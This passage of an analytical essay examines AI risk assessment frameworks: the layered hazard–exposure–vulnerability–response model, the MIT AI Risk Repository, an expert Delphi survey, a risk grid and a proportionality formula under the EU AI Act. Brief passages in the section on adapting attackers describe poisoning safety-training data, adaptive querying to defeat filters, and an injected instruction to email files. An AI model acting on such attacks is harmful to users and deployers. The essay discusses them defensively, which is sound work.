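| Hazard: false answers | A wrong date in a history essay | A wrong dose | Helper: link to a textbook page. Adviser: answer only from vetted, current medical texts |
| Hazard: access to data | Only what the pupil types | The list of medicines | Adviser: fetch only the entries that a question requires |
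| Exposure | Pupils' learning, marks and privacy | Patients' lives, health and medical records | Helper: store as little as possible. Adviser: start with a few hundred users |
| Vulnerability | Youth, too little knowledge to spot an error | Illness, worry, several medicines at once | Helper: teach pupils to check answers. Adviser: ask about other conditions first |
| Response | A teacher reads the essay a few days later | Nobody sees the advice before the patient acts on it | Helper: leave marking to the teacher. Adviser: have a pharmacist approve any change of dose |

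Several of the remedies follow Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, who recommend that professionals oversee important medical advice and that teachers keep control of grading.

Only the first row is the same in both columns. If the model gives one false answer in a thousand and each product gives 100,000 answers a month, each product gives about 100 false answers a month. A better model would help both companies. The other rows depend on the product, and some remedies would suit one product and ruin the other. The homework helper could refuse all questions about medicines and remain almost as useful, but the health adviser would be useless if it did.

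The table also shows who can act. The model's developer can test it and improve its accuracy, but only the two companies know who their users are and whether a teacher or a pharmacist is available. An assessment of the model alone would cover only the first row and part of the second.

However, a pupil with diabetes can ask the homework helper how much insulin to take. The hazard and exposure then come from the right-hand column, but the response comes from the left, where a teacher reads essays and never sees the question about insulin. Ferrigno and colleagues recommend a "what-if" analysis for this reason. The assessor starts with broad scenarios, such as AI in law enforcement, and divides them into specific ones, such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence. For the most capable general-purpose models, the list has to include all the scenarios that apply to high-risk systems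 and more. This is thorough, but an assessor can never be sure the list is complete, and a small company may not have time to make a long one.

### Where does a driver belong?

Nobody checks the health adviser's advice. Under the layered model, an assessor could record this as a missing control procedure, which Novelli and colleagues count as vulnerability, or as a lack of human oversight, which belongs to response. Recording it as both would count the same gap twice.

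The choice can also change the result, so two assessors who agree on every fact about the health adviser could give it different scores. According to Ferrigno and colleagues, the likelihood of harm depends on hazard and response, while its severity depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A missing overseer therefore raises the estimated likelihood of harm if the assessor files it under response, and the estimated severity if it goes under vulnerability.

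Other researchers define the layers differently. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, define vulnerability as a weakness inside the AI system and hazard as a source of harm outside it. Biased training data would then probably be a vulnerability, whereas for Novelli and colleagues it is a hazard. Xia and colleagues also reviewed 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations. None stated which of these factors it covered, so they had to infer this from each framework's questions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably.

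Defenders of the layered model can reasonably reply that assessors avoid double counting if they stick to one rule, as with the zinc roof. Simpson and colleagues count inaction as a response, so an assessor who follows them can put every safeguard, present or missing, under response and keep vulnerability for the characteristics of the people exposed. This rule is less natural for a country that has never had a competent regulator, because that looks more like a lasting weakness than a decision not to act. The assessor could instead put the lack of a regulator under vulnerability and keep response for specific measures such as inspections or recalls.

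Entering the same factor twice in the table does harm when someone adds up the scores or uses them to decide on a legal category. It matters less when a government uses the table to find gaps, because listing a missing regulator twice still shows that one is needed.

### Safeguards that raise the risk

Novelli and colleagues define response as existing measures that "counteract or mitigate risk", but they later write that responses "may increase or decrease" the risk of a particular system. These statements conflict, because a measure that raises the risk would not count as a response under the definition.

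Safeguards sometimes raise risks. A company may keep records of a chatbot's conversations to supervise it, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count logs that contain secrets among the common failures of deployed systems. They also note that safety training gives attackers a new target, since someone who slips poisoned examples into the safety data can teach the model to comply with harmful requests. If the health adviser's filter blocks every question about doses, some patients will turn to another chatbot that has neither a filter nor their list of medicines.

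Assessors can fix this by keeping Simpson and colleagues' broader version of the determinant and recording separately whether each response helps or harms. An assessment can then show a net risk higher than the intrinsic risk, which is useful for a company to know before it installs a safeguard. But of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only two considered risks that safeguards create or leave behind, both briefly, and one of these only includes a question about whether any residual risks remain.

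### Attackers adapt

People who attack AI systems look for weak points and change their approach when defenders fix them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, for example, describe an attacker who sends many queries and adjusts each one based on the model's earlier answers. Climate hazards also respond to human action in some ways, since emissions make heatwaves hotter, but a storm does not look for the weakest point in a sea wall or change its route when engineers repair the wall. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* allows for treating a threat from such an attacker as a type of hazard, which gives it a place in the scheme, but the hazard then depends on the response.

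An assessor who enters "99 per cent effective" for a filter under response can be right about the filter but still misjudge the risk, because people can try more than once. Suppose the filter stops 99 per cent of attempts to extract dangerous instructions. A single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, but if one person makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Someone who learns from each failure would need fewer attempts to reach the same chance.

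Many harms from AI involve no attacker, as when the health adviser gives a wrong dose by mistake. The past rate of such errors is a fair guide to the future rate as long as the model and its users stay much the same. The framework also allows drivers in different determinants to interact, so an assessor can record that a new filter will change how attackers behave. Dikes pose a milder version of this problem when they attract settlers.

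Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's more practical answer is to prefer safeguards that limit what a system can do over those that depend on the model detecting an attack. If the office assistant has no tool for sending mail, it cannot email a confidential file to anyone, however cleverly the attacker words the instruction. An assessor can enter that safeguard without guessing how attackers will adapt. For filters and other safeguards that a persistent attacker can defeat, the assessor has to date the entry, describe the assumed attacker, and revise the entry when attackers find a new method.

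## What counts as a separate type of AI risk?

To fill in the outermost layer of the model, an assessor has to decide which things are separate risks and which only drive a risk already on the list. The question comes up when legal scholars consider liability alongside the risk from an AI system, and in catalogues of AI risks, where a wrong answer can lead to counting the same danger more than once.

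### Risks from outside the system

Novelli and colleagues call a neighbouring risk extrinsic if it lies outside the AI system, as market, liability and infrastructure risks do.

Their most detailed example is software that diagnoses skin cancer. Biases in the software may cause it to misdiagnose some patients, and outdated liability law may leave it unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company is responsible. They conclude that the unclear liability makes the misdiagnoses worse and raises the overall risk to patients.

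Novelli and colleagues don't explain how unclear liability would lead to more misdiagnoses. Plausibly, a company has less reason to test its software on all skin colours if it expects the hospital to pay for missed melanomas. Unclear liability would then increase misdiagnoses, which is a compounding interaction. If the law makes no difference to how carefully anyone tests, the patient suffers two separate losses, a missed cancer and no compensation, and the interaction is aggregate. Novelli and colleagues introduce the case as aggregate and then call the risks compounded. The distinction matters because clearer law would reduce missed cancers only if the interaction is compounding.

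Liability also appears twice in their scheme, as an extrinsic risk and, when liability rules are missing, as a driver of vulnerability. An assessor can avoid entering it twice by asking who would bear the loss. Patients who cannot get compensation are more vulnerable, so missing liability rules belong under the risk to patients. The hospital's risk of a ruinous lawsuit is separate. The hazard is a claim for damages, the exposure is the hospital's money and reputation, the vulnerability is a lack of insurance, and the response is a contract under which the software company pays.

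Infrastructure failures can cause harm even when the AI works well. If a hospital's network fails, doctors lose access to the diagnostic software, however accurate it is. Harm from AI can also lead to wider risks to innovation, economic sustainability, a country's control of its own digital technology and the distribution of power. This list could go on indefinitely, so it is sensible to include only related risks that could change the decision. A hospital choosing diagnostic software should consider network failures, but it doesn't need to consider Europe's digital sovereignty.

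### Risks that regulation creates

A ban or a safety rule can itself do harm, and Novelli and colleagues call this an ancillary risk. For example, a ban on an AI system may deprive people of its benefits, hold back innovation, or push them towards a worse substitute.

Suppose a regulator bans a skin-cancer program that misses 10 of every 100 melanomas. If the patients then see dermatologists who miss 6, the ban saves lives. But in a region with few dermatologists, some patients would wait months and others would use an untested phone app that misses 30, so the ban would lead to more deaths. The regulator cannot tell which case applies from the program's error rate alone.

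Rules short of a ban can have similar effects. A large company can spread the cost of tests and paperwork over many customers, while a small rival may decide not to enter the market. Hospitals would then have fewer suppliers, which is a loss even if every remaining product is safer.

Ancillary risks are easy to overlook or exaggerate because nobody records the cancers that a banned program would have found. Companies facing regulation also have an interest in exaggerating them. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence of what people would use instead. The assessor should also count the extra deaths only once, either under responses that raise the risk or under ancillary risks.

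### The MIT catalogue

In the other sense, risk types are categories of harm from AI. The largest list of these is the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for existing classifications of AI risk and copied their entries into one database, which now holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The most recent expansion, Version 4, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

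The team sorted the entries in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy classifies a risk by who causes it (a human, an AI system, or both or unclear), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
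- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These contain 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

Sorting risks by both cause and domain helps distinguish risks that share a name. "Privacy" can refer to a chatbot that leaks a person's medical details from its training data, or to a government that uses AI to watch its citizens. The Causal Taxonomy classifies the leak as accidental and caused by an AI system, and the surveillance as intentional and caused by humans. The Domain Taxonomy places the leak under privacy and the surveillance under malicious actors.

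Existing frameworks attribute 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions. They place 62 per cent after deployment and 13 per cent before it. These percentages measure what authors have written about, so they don't show that deployed systems cause most of the harm. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

Some subdomains in the Domain Taxonomy are causes of harm, although the team describes that taxonomy as covering the harm that follows a risk and the Causal Taxonomy as covering what comes before it. The Causal Taxonomy has no place for specific causes such as opacity or a race between companies, and these appear as subdomains instead. The subdomain "competitive dynamics", for example, refers to a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, and those systems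 cause the harm.

### Other attempts to separate risks from causes

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, listed risks separately from their sources. They reviewed 86 documents and found 13 categories of large-scale risk, such as harm to democracy, and 50 contributing sources, such as opaque AI networks and unclear responsibility. But governance appears in both lists. The risk category "governance" is defined partly as regulatory and oversight failures, and the sources include limitations in governance frameworks. The study documented how academics describe the subject, so the overlap may come from the literature it reviewed.

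The auditing organisation Eticas separates a risk from the mechanisms through which it appears. For example, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) treats the leakage of personal data as one risk with two mechanisms. A model may reveal data that someone has entered into its context, or it may reproduce data memorised in training. The taxonomy grades these mechanisms differently. A model gets the worst severity score if it discloses entered data in 60 per cent of trials, but the threshold for memorised data is 30 per cent, because the people concerned do not know that the model holds their data.

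The method was tested on published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed an email address in none of the trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, in 51 per cent after one example and in 84 per cent after three. In the layered model, the mechanisms are hazard drivers, and an auditor can measure each one without adding a new risk to the list. However, Eticas has a top-level category called "Organisational Readiness", which fits better under response.

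### How 272 experts rated the risks

A list of this kind doesn't show which risks are worst. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the repository's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the others' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held in September, October and November 2025.

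For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible civilisation-scale harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

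These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
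| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With mitigations, five risks still had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three of them are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. The other two were environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10 per cent. Even with mitigations, every risk was at 5 per cent or more.

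These estimates are high, and some may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. The financial threshold can also include changes that few people would call a catastrophe. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers losing salaries of $100,000 for a year would meet it, even if society as a whole were better off. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. Saeri and colleagues also described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

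The experts also used a five-point scale to rate the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups, such as developers, governments and users. They judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among 14 economic sectors, they judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

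Saeri and colleagues defined "vulnerability" as exposure plus sensitivity to harm, so it combines two determinants. An office that uses AI for nearly everything but could easily manage without it might get the same score as a clinic that uses it for one vital diagnosis. The office could lower its score by using AI less, while the clinic would need a second opinion on the diagnosis. The two scenarios are closer to the layered model because they show how much the experts expect a response to reduce each risk.

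### Which entries are drivers?

A simple test is whether an entry describes a harm or only something that makes other harms more likely. Several of the 24 entries fall into the second group.

| Place in a layered model | Entries from the list |
|---|---|
| Risk with its own harm | Weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, environmental harm |
| Driver of hazard | Dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, lack of transparency |
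| Driver of vulnerability | Overreliance on AI |
| Missing response | Governance failure |
| Outside pressure on developers | Competitive dynamics |
| Interaction between hazards | Multi-agent risks |

Some experts in the study made the same point in their comments. One called competitive dynamics "upstream" of many other risks, and another described multi-agent risks as more a catalyst than a separate risk. A third thought that a lack of transparency had no important social effects in itself, because other entries covered its consequences better. One expert objected to rating governments as vulnerable to governance failure, since a government that fails to govern is responsible for the failure and is not usually the one harmed.

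The clearest overlap is between "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues classify harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misaligned goals or an accident. The experts didn't always follow this rule. One justified a high rating for dangerous capabilities by citing deaths from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which belong under weapons by that rule.

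The same thing happened with competitive dynamics. One expert cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, arguing that competition pushes companies to build chatbots that keep users talking. A comment on toxic content also referred to loss of life. Both comments may be right about the causes, but adding up the harm under the two entries could count the same death twice.

The overlap matters if a reader combines the probabilities of different risks. For example, a race between developers could lead one of them to skip safety tests on a model that turns out to be very good at hacking, and criminals could then use it for an attack that costs $150 billion. This one catastrophe could raise the ratings for competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Under business as usual, the three have probabilities of 16.6, 21.5 and 21.0 per cent. The chance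 of at least one catastrophe among them is 21.5 per cent if they overlap as much as possible and 59.1 per cent, their sum, if they never overlap. The study doesn't establish where in this range the answer lies, because nobody asked the experts how the risks depend on each other. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the 18 high probabilities as evidence that some catastrophe is very likely, since the outcomes are probably correlated.

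The benefits of safeguards also overlap. Mitigations lowered the estimate for competitive dynamics by about 10 points and the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by about 9, but these reductions can't be added to get a total of 19. If a slower AI race leads to better testing and therefore fewer cyberattacks, part of the improvement is counted in both figures.

Saeri and colleagues write that they chose the repository's list partly because its entries were designed not to overlap. But Slattery and colleagues, several of whom also ran the expert study, state that the domains are not mutually exclusive.

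There is still a good case for ranking drivers. A minister deciding whether to spend money on slowing the AI race or on defending hospitals from hackers might reasonably want both options on one list. Epidemiologists do something similar when they attribute a single lung cancer to both smoking and asbestos. But such shares can add up to more than 100 per cent, so epidemiologists don't add together the deaths attributed to each cause. A ranking of drivers would estimate how much harm removing each one would prevent. The Delphi study instead asked how much harm each entry would cause, a question that works better for cyberattacks than for competition.

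Some entries can also be classified in more than one way. Power centralisation is a harm to people who lose their say in how their country is run. It can also be a driver, because a very powerful company may be able to block safety rules. An assessor can treat it as the main risk in one assessment and as a neighbouring risk in another, just as a city can assess a power cut as its main problem or as part of a heatwave.

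### What a catalogue is good for

A causal model starts from a scenario that somebody has already thought of. An engineer can work out each step of a cyberattack on a bank without noticing that the same AI system also discriminates against the bank's customers. A catalogue of risks helps people think of scenarios they would otherwise miss. The 74 frameworks in the repository cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the widest covers 20. Only 7 per cent mention multi-agent risks, and 3 per cent the welfare of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews to see which ones they have never considered.

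The same goes for causes within one risk. Eticas lists a third mechanism for personal data leaks, in which one customer's data turns up in another customer's session. Its auditors have not yet written a test for this, so they leave the entry empty, and clients can see that the audit did not cover it.

A shared list also lets people connect information collected for different purposes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses its risk categories to sort reports of AI incidents and has mapped more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents to risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A regulator interested in fraud can look up past cases and existing rules under one heading. A detailed model of one kind of fraud would not make this possible, or give a shared vocabulary to a lawyer and an engineer who mean different things by "privacy".

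The MIT repository leaves out risks that no author has described, as well as frameworks that cover only one industry or one kind of risk. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also start from a list of systemic risks, so they need to look for risks that aren't on it.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a way to combine the two tools. Assessors start from a taxonomy of hazards, which helps them identify and sort concerns. The listed hazards are only illustrative, so assessors have to add others that fit the particular AI system, and then trace how each could lead to harm. An assessor who finds "competitive dynamics" in a catalogue can treat it the same way. Instead of scoring it separately, they can add it to the model where it has its effect, for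 example as a pressure that shortens testing before release.

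## How does the layered model assign a legal risk category?

Novelli and colleagues get from drivers to legal duties in two steps, because a court or software company can't tell which duties apply from a list of drivers alone. The assessor first describes a risk scenario with the four determinants, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and uses a grid to find which of the AI Act's four risk categories applies. The assessor then checks that category with a formula from constitutional law, which compares what the rules sacrifice with what they protect.

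One example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Courts in some countries use such predictions when deciding on bail, sentences or early release, so a wrong prediction can keep someone in prison.

### From drivers to likelihood and severity

The hazard drivers are opacity, unreliability, outdated or incomplete training data, and low validity, meaning the software doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where the police patrol. These drivers can compound, as in a chatbot. Biased data do less harm if the software is transparent, because a defence lawyer can find and contest them.

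Novelli and colleagues count the defendants and the legal principles at stake as exposed. They add that the assessor also has to weigh the principles the software serves, including public safety and legal certainty. Principles can conflict within a single design. For example, a developer who wants equal treatment may remove all personal details from the data, but the software then ignores a defendant's efforts at rehabilitation.

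Vulnerability includes the defendants' own disadvantages, as well as judges and lawyers who know too little about data to question a prediction. One possible response is a rule against using postcodes, which help predict crime but can stand in for ethnicity or class. Related risks include lawsuits over unjust detention, which could discourage investors.

In Novelli and colleagues' scheme, hazard and response drivers determine the likelihood of harm, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine its severity. They write that the hazard is "heavier" when its drivers are greater and more likely to combine, but they give no weights, thresholds or other method for turning the drivers into either estimate. Two assessors could agree that the software is opaque and that its data are ten years old, and still disagree about whether the chance of an unjust decision is 15 or 45 per cent. Novelli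 and colleagues don't make this estimate in their own example. They assume that the software falls into the "unacceptable" category and move on to the formula.

The scheme also misplaces some effects. A judge's inability to interpret a prediction makes an unjust sentence more likely, but it falls under vulnerability and so counts only towards severity. A fast appeal might free a wrongly detained person after a week instead of a year, which makes the harm less severe, but an appeal is a response and so counts only towards likelihood. An assessor can avoid both errors by asking whether each driver changes the likelihood, the severity or both.

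### The grid

Novelli and colleagues divide likelihood into five equal bands and severity into five levels.

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
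| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

A small change in the estimated chance of serious harm can move a system from minimal to high risk, skipping the "limited" category. At 19 per cent, its provider has few or no duties, but at 21 per cent the provider needs risk management, documentation and human oversight. Every law with categories has boundaries, but nobody can estimate the chance of an unjust sentence to within two percentage points. An assessor whose estimate ranges from 10 to 30 per cent could assign either category and has no rule for choosing between them.

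The lowest band is very wide, covering both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-six chance. A system with a 15 per cent chance of major harm is only a "limited" risk, and the main duty in that category is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. That rule is very lenient if "major" includes death, but Novelli and colleagues name the five levels of severity without defining them.

The assessor also has to know what the percentage refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* compares this problem with a weather forecast, where listeners may disagree about what a 40 per cent chance of rain means. Suppose a court uses the prediction software on 1,000 defendants a year, and the software causes an unjust detention in one case in 100. Each defendant has a 1 per cent chance of suffering this serious harm, so the software counts as a minimal risk. The chance that at least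 one defendant suffers it during the year is above 99.9 per cent, so the software counts as an unacceptable risk. Both calculations are correct, and the grid has no rule for choosing between them.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix, a grid like this one, can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When more likely harms tend to be milder, decisions made with a matrix can be worse than random ones.

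Novelli and colleagues' grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In the second step of their method, they score a major interest as 16 and a light one as 1. If the assessor uses the same numbers for harm, a 19 per cent chance of major harm has an expected value of about 3, and a 61 per cent chance of light harm has an expected value of about 0.6. The grid rates the first risk "limited" and the second "high", although the first is about five times larger. Kaplan and Garrick argued that expected value isn't the only way to compare risks, but people who worry about rare disasters would object even more strongly to this ranking.

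The grid is an illustration, and Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might rate a moderate harm with a likelihood of 20 to 40 per cent as high-risk. A regulator could define the severity levels, split the lowest band and specify whether likelihood is per person or per year. These changes would remove the worst results, but not the steep boundaries or the problem of deriving a percentage from the drivers.

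### The weight formula

The second step is to check whether the category is too strict or too lenient. Novelli and colleagues start from the principle in British safety law that companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". On a common interpretation, a company has to keep reducing a risk until the extra sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis is less demanding, because it justifies a measure only if the costs don't exceed the benefits. It also usually values everything in market prices, which are a poor measure of fundamental rights.

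For a way to measure "grossly disproportionate", they turned to the German legal theorist Robert Alexy. Alexy's test for laws that restrict a constitutional principle has three parts. The law must promote some other principle. No equally effective law may exist that interferes less. Finally, the more a law damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy expressed the last part as a formula, which Novelli and colleagues simplify:

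W = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

Here *x* is the principle that the AI system serves and the rules restrict, such as public safety, and *y* is the principle that the system threatens, such as privacy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ix | How much the category's rules interfere with the principle the system serves | Minimal risk 1, limited 2, high 4, unacceptable 16 |
| Wx | The importance of that principle in general, apart from this case | 1, 2, 4 or 16 |
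| Cy | The importance of satisfying the threatened principle in this scenario | Light 1, moderate 2, severe 4, major 16 |
| Wy | The importance of the threatened principle in general | 1, 2, 4 or 16 |
| W | The weight of the principle served relative to the principle threatened | Accepted range: 1 to 4 |

The scale uses powers of two (2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2⁴). The formula accounts for the risk scenario through Cy, which should be higher when the hazard is worse, the people are more vulnerable or the safeguards are weaker.

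If W is above 1, the principle that the system serves outweighs the one it threatens. Novelli and colleagues consider a category proportionate if W is between 1 and 4. A value below 1 suggests that the rules are too soft, and above 4 the rules sacrifice too much. An upper limit higher than 1 fits the British principle, which lets the costs of safety exceed the benefits to some extent. But Novelli and colleagues don't derive the figure of 4. They call the range reasonable for the numbers in their example.

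They also leave out one of Alexy's factors, the reliability of the assumptions behind the numbers. A guess about how much a ban would harm public safety therefore counts as much as a measurement.

### The reoffending example recalculated

For the prediction software, the principle served is public safety and the threatened principle is that courts punish people only for their own guilt. Novelli and colleagues give both a general importance of 4, give the second a concrete importance of 4, and set the interference at 16:

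W = (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4

This is at the upper edge of the range, so they conclude that the category is appropriate.

They don't make clear which category they have tested, however. They start by assuming that the software is an unacceptable risk, but then describe 16 as the interference from the "high-risk" category, which has a value of 4 on their scale. With 4, the result is:

W = (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1

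This result is also inside the range, so both banning the software and only regulating it would pass the test. The test rules out the two lighter categories, which give results of 1/2 and 1/4.

The example has other slips, and the published article in *Digital Society* contains the same numbers as the earlier draft. Novelli and colleagues describe the interference of 16 as affecting legal certainty, but the principle in the formula is safety. They call 2 "light", but on their scale light is 1 and 2 is moderate. In two earlier calculations they set Cy at 8, which isn't on the scale. One of these is (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, which is within the range. If the assessor replaces the 8 with 4, the next value down on the scale, the result is 8 and the category fails, but with 16, the next value up, the result is 2 and the category passes.

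These slips are easy to correct, but applying the same calculation to other systems shows a deeper problem with the range. In the table below, the numbers for the reoffending software come from Novelli and colleagues, and the other two cases are invented. The spam filter serves security (importance 4) and occasionally delays an email, a light harm (1) to freedom of communication (importance 4). The social-scoring system serves administrative convenience (importance 1) and does major harm (16) to equality (importance 4).

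| Category tested | Reoffending software | Spam filter | Social scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 4, passes | 16, fails | 1/4, fails |
| High | 1, passes | 4, passes | 1/16, fails |
| Limited | 1/2, fails | 2, passes | 1/32, fails |
| Minimal | 1/4, fails | 1, passes | 1/64, fails |

Three of the four categories pass for the spam filter, including the one that imposes the full set of high-risk duties, but none passes for social scoring. The result for a ban on social scoring is below 1, which should mean that the rules are too soft, yet no rule is stricter than a ban.

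An assessor could fix this by choosing the category whose result is closest to 1. The reoffending software would then be high-risk, the spam filter minimal-risk and social scoring unacceptable, which are all reasonable classifications. But two of the three cases are invented, so this shows only that the formula can give reasonable results when someone chooses suitable numbers.

The formula also fails to measure how much harm the rules prevent. Cy reflects the size of the danger, whereas the British principle compares the sacrifice with the *reduction* in danger. Suppose human oversight removes nearly all the unjust predictions in one court and almost none in another, where overworked judges approve whatever the software suggests. High-risk rules would prevent far more harm in the first court, but the formula gives the same result for both if the original danger is the same. To correct this,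 the assessor would have to estimate Cy separately for each category, based on how much harm that category's rules would prevent.

### How the final Act treats reoffending software

The example starts from "unacceptable" because Novelli and colleagues used a May 2023 draft of the Act. That draft banned software that assessed people's risk of offending or reoffending from their characteristics, including location and past criminal behaviour.

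The European Commission lists "individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction" among nine prohibited practices, but the ban in Article 5 of the final EU AI Act is narrower. It applies only if the prediction relies solely on profiling a person or on assessing their personality traits. Other software that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending is high-risk under Annex III. The legal category therefore depends on the information used to make the prediction, which the layered model treats as a hazard driver.

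The weight formula can reproduce the legal line between software that judges people only by their profile and software that also considers the facts of the case. An assessor might rate the threat to the principle of guilt as major (16) for the first kind and severe (4) for the second. With a rating of 16, a ban gives a result of 1 and passes, while high-risk rules give 1/4 and fail. But the assessor has to rate the first threat as major before doing any arithmetic, and that rating determines the result.

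The choice of category also affects when the rules apply. The ban took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and postponed them. Companies shouldn't plan for a further delay, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), because legislators chose fixed dates that don't depend on the completion of technical standards. High-risk systems already in use by then generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

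If a police force's older software relies solely on profiles, using it has been illegal since February 2025. If the software also considers the facts of the case, the force may have until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk rules. Both categories, prohibited and high-risk, pass Novelli and colleagues' test with their own numbers.

### Can rights share one scale?

Many lawyers would reject the formula even with better numbers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* cites several scholars to support the view that measuring the value of a fundamental right may be inherently contradictory. Safety and the right to a fair trial have no common unit, so a score of 4 may not mean the same thing for both.

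Some rights may also have a core that no benefit can justify violating. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights calls human dignity inviolable and requires any limit on a right to respect its essence. But a formula that multiplies and divides allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any right.

Novelli and colleagues accept part of this. They write that nobody can fix compulsory values for rights in advance and that attempts to strictly rank the EU's fundamental rights have failed. They leave the protection of the essential core of these rights to the EU's Court of Justice. They say they use numbers for clarity and that an assessor could compare the same factors without them, for instance by checking whether one option is at least as good as another for every principle and better for at least one. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can choose rationally between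 things that have no common measure if they reason systematically and acknowledge the limits of their judgements.

Sen's point is a fair answer to the claim that incomparable rights make all reasoned choice impossible. Judges regularly weigh privacy against security, and a judge who had to write down "severe" or "moderate" would give critics something specific to dispute. But comparing options without numbers gives no answer in hard cases, where each option is better for a different principle. For example, banning software that predicts reoffending protects defendants better than high-risk rules do, but those rules preserve more of whatever the software contributes to public safety.

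The formula's result is fragile. Novelli and colleagues note that it might leave the accepted range if the principle of guilt were worth 2 instead of 4. It would in fact double to 8. The verdict therefore depends on a one-step difference in a value that nobody can measure, and reporting only "8, disproportionate" hides this. Assessors who use the formula should at least show which changes in the inputs would reverse the result.

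*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* argues that risk can be quantified without abandoning fundamental rights if the numbers form part of a broader legal balance. It also shows that the Act already balances competing values. For example, the Act prohibits emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, which legislators judged important enough. This weakens Novelli and colleagues' complaint that the Act ignores competing values, though legislators struck the balance in advance for whole classes of systems. The article recommends a "severity-first" approach to classification, whereas Novelli and colleagues' grid gives an unlikely major harm a lower risk category than a very likely light one.

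### Ranking rights without weights

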